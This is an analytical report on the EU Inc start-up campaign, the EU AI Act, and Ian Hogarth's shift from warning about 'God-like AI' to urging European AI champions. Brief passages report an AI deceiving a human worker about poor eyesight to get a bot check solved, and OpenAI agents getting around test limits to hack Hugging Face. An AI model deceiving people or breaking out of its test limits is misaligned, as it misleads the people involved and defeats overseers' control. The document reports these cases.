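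With 100 days left until the end-of-year deadline, they published a letter with five demands. They wanted founders to be free to register in any member state, wherever they operate, and the legal form to be open to every company, whatever its size or industry. They also wanted a single European register, employees to pay tax on stock options only when they sell their shares, and local labour law and taxes to continue to apply. Daniel Ek signed the letter, as did Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral. Tech.eu's partial list of signatories includes nobody from Plural.

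To illustrate the tax demand, suppose an employee has the right to buy 10,000 shares at €1 each and buys them when they are worth €11 each. She has gained €100,000 on paper. If her country taxes that gain immediately at 40%, she owes €40,000 before she has sold any shares, and the company may fail before she can sell them. People in that position would sensibly prefer a higher salary, which a young company often can't afford.

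National governments settled their negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). IO+'s *European startups reject watered-down EU-Inc proposal* (2026) describes four changes that the campaign objected to. National authorities could challenge a company's choice of where to register. Only companies with up to 750 employees or €150m in revenue could use the stock-option scheme. There would be no central register or simplified insolvency rules.

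A start-up would reach the limits on stock options only if it did well, but investors and employees plan for success from the beginning. The lack of a single EU register would matter sooner, because an investor would still have to check ownership in one of 27 national registers, which is much of the work that deterred Klinger's angel investors. Without common insolvency rules, closing a company would also cost more in some countries than in others.

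In late October, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported obstacles that made adoption in 2026 difficult. On 19 November, at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, the campaign asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. Tech.eu's *EU–INC calls on von der Leyen to withdraw and re-table EU Inc* (2026) reported that the campaign wanted the Commission to start again. A week later, Tech.eu's *EU-INC is in crisis but $1M-backed Shuttle isn’t waiting for Europe* (2026) described the plan as in crisis.

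Withdrawing the proposal is risky because a new one would go back to the same governments, which would have the same objections. The campaign still favours it because three-way talks between the Commission, Council and Parliament usually end in further compromises, so the original provisions are unlikely to return. A standard company form is also useful only if many people use it. If the first version disappoints, investors may learn to avoid it, and a later amendment might not win them back. That seems a good reason to hold out for the register and the free choice of where to register. The limit on stock options looks easier to fix later, since raising a threshold wouldn't change how the system works.

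The same day at Slush, a separate group of founders gave Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen a declaration that asked the EU to speed up EU Inc. The two appeals are consistent if the founders meant the original plan, but they could confuse a Commission official. Butcher (2026), in *Tech founders worth €100bn tell Europe to get its sh*t together*, counts more than 40 founders, while Tech.eu's *€100B in company value, one shared ambition* (2026) gives more than 35. Delo.ua's *Європейські технокомпанії закликали розблокувати €12 трлн заощаджень громадян для інвестицій у стартапи*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times's report, gives 36 and names Ek, Guillaume Clément of Dailymotion and Thomas Plantenga of Vinted. Johannes Reck of the travel company GetYourGuide also backed it. None of these four works at Plural, but they are only four of about forty founders, so Plural's founders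 may or may not have signed.

The declaration also asked the EU to steer more of Europe's household savings, which exceed €12 trillion, towards technology companies. Reck wanted changes to the rules for pension funds and insurers. Gore-Coty of Plural has also looked to pension funds for the largest funding rounds.

### Would EU Inc weaken workers' rights?

Trade unions are the most important opponents of EU Inc. IO+ reports that the European Trade Union Confederation thinks it puts 70 years of social progress at risk. A company could register in the country whose laws suited it best, keep little more than a letterbox there, and avoid the rules on workers' rights where its staff worked. Notaries, who stand to lose fees if founders can do without them, have raised similar concerns. Plural also has a financial interest, since it stands to gain if its companies can raise money more easily.

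The campaign replies that employment protections would still apply where people work, and that companies would pay tax where they do business. This answers much of the objection. For example, a programmer in Munich would keep her German notice period and holiday even if her employer was registered in Tallinn.

It doesn't fully answer the concern about workers' say in how a company is run. A German company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany must give workers' representatives half the seats on its supervisory board. That duty comes from the law on German company forms, so a company with a different form could avoid it even if all its staff worked in Munich. Few start-ups become that large, but the campaign aims to produce more that do. The EU could require any EU Inc above a certain size to follow the board-seat rules of the country where most of its staff work. Founders would keep a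 simple form while the company was small, and unions would have less reason to fear its success.

Reck blames "vested interests", including notaries and unions, for the lack of a compromise. That description fits notaries' fees better than workers' board seats, which workers won through law and could lose. IO+ notes that some blame weak worker protections for the failure of the Societas Europaea, an earlier European company form. If they are right, stronger protections might help EU Inc survive.

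### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates the AI that companies make and use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Makers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't cover AI built solely for military use, so most of Helsing's work falls outside it.

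The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Commission then reconsidered that last stage. In 2025 it denied that it would pause the Act. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that a coalition including the digital-rights group EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC urged it not to reopen the law, warning that even limited changes could roll back fundamental rights. In November the Commission proposed changes anyway, as part of a package that the EESC's *Digital Omnibus* describes as an attempt to simplify EU digital law and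 make AI development easier.

The package would delay the high-risk duties by up to 16 months, to December 2027 at the latest, for uses such as hiring, and by up to 12 months for AI in regulated products. The German industry federation BDI asked for 24 months and a faster procedure in its *Digital fitness check*, because it didn't think the EU could pass the delay before August 2026. If the EU didn't pass it in time, the duties for hiring and credit systems took effect that month; otherwise, companies have longer to prepare.

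In 2025, as the Commission was moving to loosen the AI Act, Tamkivi, a founder of Plural, and Risto Uuk argued that the EU should cut national paperwork and leave its AI safeguards alone. Their comparison of the two is sensible for most start-ups, because a company that builds an ordinary product on someone else's model has few duties under the Act, while any company that raises money abroad has to deal with company law.

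The argument is weaker for a start-up that sells hiring software. It has to pay for much the same risk checks and records as a large competitor with far less revenue, the same problem small companies have with notary bills. Still, Tamkivi's opposition to loosening the Act went against Plural's most obvious financial interest, because a looser Act would save money for any AI company the firm owns outside defence.

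Hogarth's essay never mentions the Act, and his complaints were about notaries and universities, so his remark that regulation isn't the core problem shouldn't count as support for the Act. He has separately called for governments to control the most advanced AI research, which would go much further than the Act does.

Hinrikus signed the EU Inc petition, which is about company law, and Helioui has complained about military procurement. Neither position implies a view of the AI Act. At Slush, Reck called for the EU to scale back the Act, and European executives signed open letters in 2023 and 2025 asking for a softer law or a delay. Whether or not any of Plural's four founders also signed, other people's signatures are not evidence of what the founders think.

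## How does Hogarth's case for European champions fit with his warnings about AI?

In April 2023, nineteen months before Hogarth asked in the Financial Times how Europe had lost its lead in AI, he asked the field's leaders in the same newspaper to slow down. His essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, begins at a dinner party in London that February, where he asked a researcher how far away AGI was. The researcher answered that it was "possible from now onwards". Other experts' estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect everyone alive without democratic oversight.

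Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He feared that people might be unable to control such a computer and that it could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Nobody knew how to give it the right goals, a problem that researchers call alignment. Hogarth borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the UN asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic without harming fish or producing anything toxic. The AI invents a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists could show that the explosion was very unlikely to set the atmosphere on fire, but Hogarth thought AI researchers had no comparable way to predict what a larger model would do.

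Hogarth's evidence about what AI could do dates from spring 2023, when GPT-4 had just scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. In a safety test, GPT-4 also told a worker on a hiring site that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. AI has since gone much further. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee.

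Hogarth thought competition made all this more dangerous. DeepMind, the only AGI start-up in 2012, had raised $23m that year, but by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20bn between them. Investors mostly rewarded more capable models, and he had found it hard to interest them in alignment. In 2021 fewer than 100 people worked on it across the main laboratories, including about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. Many of the people in charge told him privately that they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in.

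Hogarth wanted governments to treat ordinary AI like new medicines, which companies can sell after trials. He wanted them to treat AGI more like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments have sometimes stopped altogether. In a thought experiment, "The Island", researchers could try to build God-like AI inside one highly secure facility, and any attempt elsewhere would be illegal. Nothing could leave the facility for commercial use until it was provably safe. His real-world model was Cern, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together. He also signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He said governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips.

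No government built the Island, and the companies kept developing AI, but people are still proposing to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In 2023, some critics thought Hogarth's worry was misplaced. The research institute founded by Timnit Gebru called talk of dangerous God-like AI "hype" that helps companies raise money, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency and exploited workers. Hogarth replied that governments could deal with present and future harms at the same time.

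Hogarth disclosed that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and held personal stakes in Helsing and Anthropic. Anthropic had 42% of its team working on alignment in 2021, but he thought it was "locked in the same race" as the other companies. He promised to stop investing in companies that made the race worse, and to keep funding safety work and "narrowly useful AI". He also supported turning the leading laboratories into something like Cern, which would probably have made his Anthropic shares worth much less.

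### From the taskforce to the AI Security Institute

Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the group had an initial £100m and Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In his February 2024 progress report, Hogarth said it had taken on 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It now has more than 100, and tests leading models before companies release them.

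The name change shifted the emphasis towards cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* included a statement from Hogarth supporting it. But the Institute still studies the danger he described in 2023. Its researchers test whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade human control.

Hogarth probably still chairs the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, gives 9 December 2025 as the end of his term. But the Sunday Times called him chair in January 2026, and the institute's website still listed him as chair in June. Neither UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), which covers the changes in August, nor the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair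 of the AI Security Institute* (2026) mentions a new chair.

Hogarth seems to have said little in public about the risk of extinction since taking the job, and his best-known statements from 2025 and 2026 are about security, defence and growth. The Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November 2026. Hogarth's relative silence doesn't show that he has changed his mind, because his staff need the laboratories' cooperation, which gives him good reason to be diplomatic.

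### How the government handled his investments

Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee at the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models. On 22 September 2023 the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked the government what it had done about his conflicts of interest. Sarah Munby (2023), the department's most senior official, replied that she had reviewed all his holdings and that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures. She refused to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive.

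The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published his interests in October 2024, sixteen months after he started. It had found four of his investments to be directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his stakes in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in the AI company Faculty, although the department hadn't counted it as a conflict. The government made him give up his investment in Conjecture even though it works on alignment, which he had just promised to keep investing in.

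The department set the sale price at what the shares were worth in June 2023, so that Hogarth couldn't profit from events after he became chair. Anthropic was worth about $4bn that spring, and by November 2024 Hogarth was reporting a value of $40bn. If he sold around then, he gave up most of what his shares would have fetched. The department doesn't give the dates of the sales or name the buyers.

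His work at Plural was harder to separate from the job. He agreed to stay out of the firm's decisions about companies within the Institute's scope, and to give up any direct financial interest in them unless he was a minor, passive investor through a fund. He also promised not to pass on confidential information. But a chair who learns early what the next models can do can't forget it when he decides which other start-ups to back. His recusal doesn't cover those decisions, and the knowledge could be valuable in making them even if he never shares it with anyone at Plural.

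Stowell's questions seem to be the closest Parliament has come to criticising Hogarth's combined roles. In her September 2026 letter, Onwurah objected to a similar arrangement for Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, while working as a lobbyist for Anthropic. Hogarth's case is milder because he sold his Anthropic shares. But Onwurah also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve, and Parliament could reasonably ask the same about someone who oversees AI testing while running a venture fund.

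### The same race, described twice

Hogarth told much the same history in his essays of 2023 and 2024. DeepMind started the race, a group of rich founders created OpenAI to catch up, and investors poured in money. In 2023 the money alarmed him, and he described companies running towards a finish line without knowing what lay beyond it. In 2024 he asked how Europe had lost its lead, and used the valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to show how much Silicon Valley had gained and London had missed.

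The change is clearest in how he writes about OpenAI's founding. In 2023 he wrote that the people in the race had "persuaded themselves" that the world would be better off if their own organisation controlled God-like AI. In 2024 he quoted an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in 2015, arguing that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. That argument is very close to the reasoning Hogarth had criticised, but this time he offered it as an example of experienced founders thinking hard about how to compete.

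In the uncut 2024 essay, Hogarth doesn't discuss the dangers of AI or mention that he chaired the body testing these companies' models. Someone can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that, since it is happening, Europe is worse off without a leading company. Hogarth may well believe both, but he doesn't argue this in either essay.

### Can he be right both times?

Most of the companies Hogarth wants Europe to build have little to do with AGI. He ends the 2024 essay with fusion power plants and quantum computers, and also praises the founders of BioNTech, the German vaccine maker. He is a director of Proxima Fusion and chairs Phasecraft, which writes software for quantum computers. These choices fit his 2023 promise, which allowed him to keep funding narrow AI. Hogarth has said what he wants to fund and what he won't, but the conclusion that the essays agree is an interpretation.

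This explains his plans better than it explains his regrets. DeepMind wanted to build AGI from the start, so a European investor who gave Hassabis billions to stay independent would have been funding the race to build it. It can also be hard to tell which companies contribute to that race. Hogarth is a director of Oriole Networks, which is developing optical links between the chips in AI data centres. Faster links would make it cheaper to train large models, including the kind he fears.

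He might also argue that a country needs its own capacity if it wants a say in how the world governs AI. He made a version of this argument for middle-sized countries in *AI Nationalism* in 2018. In June 2023 he called for people to build "state capacity in AI safety", in a thread quoted in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. By capacity he then meant experts working for the government, which is much cheaper than a national AI company and doesn't add to the race. He doesn't argue in either Financial Times essay that Europe needs an AGI company in order to regulate AGI, so attributing that stronger claim to him would be an interpretation.

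Britain's experts have given it some influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on international safeguards, but only if the US and China take part. A British OpenAI might make Washington more willing to listen to ministers, but it could also make them less willing to regulate. In 2023 France resisted strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, partly to protect Mistral.

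The British government has argued more openly than Hogarth that safety testing and growth go together. When it appointed him, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the taskforce would build British leadership in both AI safety and development. Hogarth's statement that day was mostly about safety. He came closer to the government's argument in the 2023 essay, when he compared narrow AI to medicines that companies can sell after successful trials.

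A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market, but the Institute can't even force a company to hand over a model. Its access depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access has been under threat. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out, and fixing them is good for safety and for business. Those fixes help less with the systems that frightened Hogarth. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful models. In 2023 Hogarth wanted that proof before anyone could sell God-like AI.

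### Would a European champion make the race worse?

If Europe built a rival to OpenAI, the existing labs would have one more reason to hurry. Hogarth's own account of how those labs began supports this objection. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't want Google to develop AGI first, and people who left OpenAI then started Anthropic. Anthropic put a far larger share of its staff on alignment but, according to Hogarth, ended up in the same race. Good intentions probably wouldn't keep a European company out of it either, especially once its investors wanted a return.

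Hogarth could say DeepMind was a special case. Altman's email was about Google, so an independent DeepMind might have worried him less, and OpenAI might never have existed. But Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind itself was causing him "extreme mental stress", so he might have wanted a competitor even if DeepMind had stayed independent.

The best reply to the objection is that a government with a leading laboratory can bargain by offering to stop its own work if others stop theirs, as countries have done with weapons, whereas a government without one can only ask. The government would need a law that let it halt the company. The laboratory would also have to be good enough for the American and Chinese governments to care whether it stopped. A laboratory that good would already have made the race faster, so Europe would be certain to take a risk now, with only a chance of an agreement later.

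A public laboratory would at least have no investors. *Building CERN for AI*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution to build AI that people can trust. Like Hogarth's plan, it takes Cern as its model, but it would do less to slow the race. He wanted the existing companies to become the new Cern, and his Island would have made every other attempt to build AGI illegal. A European institution couldn't close OpenAI, so if it tried to build AGI, it would be another competitor. It would fit both of his essays better if it worked on alignment and narrow uses such as medicine instead of AGI.
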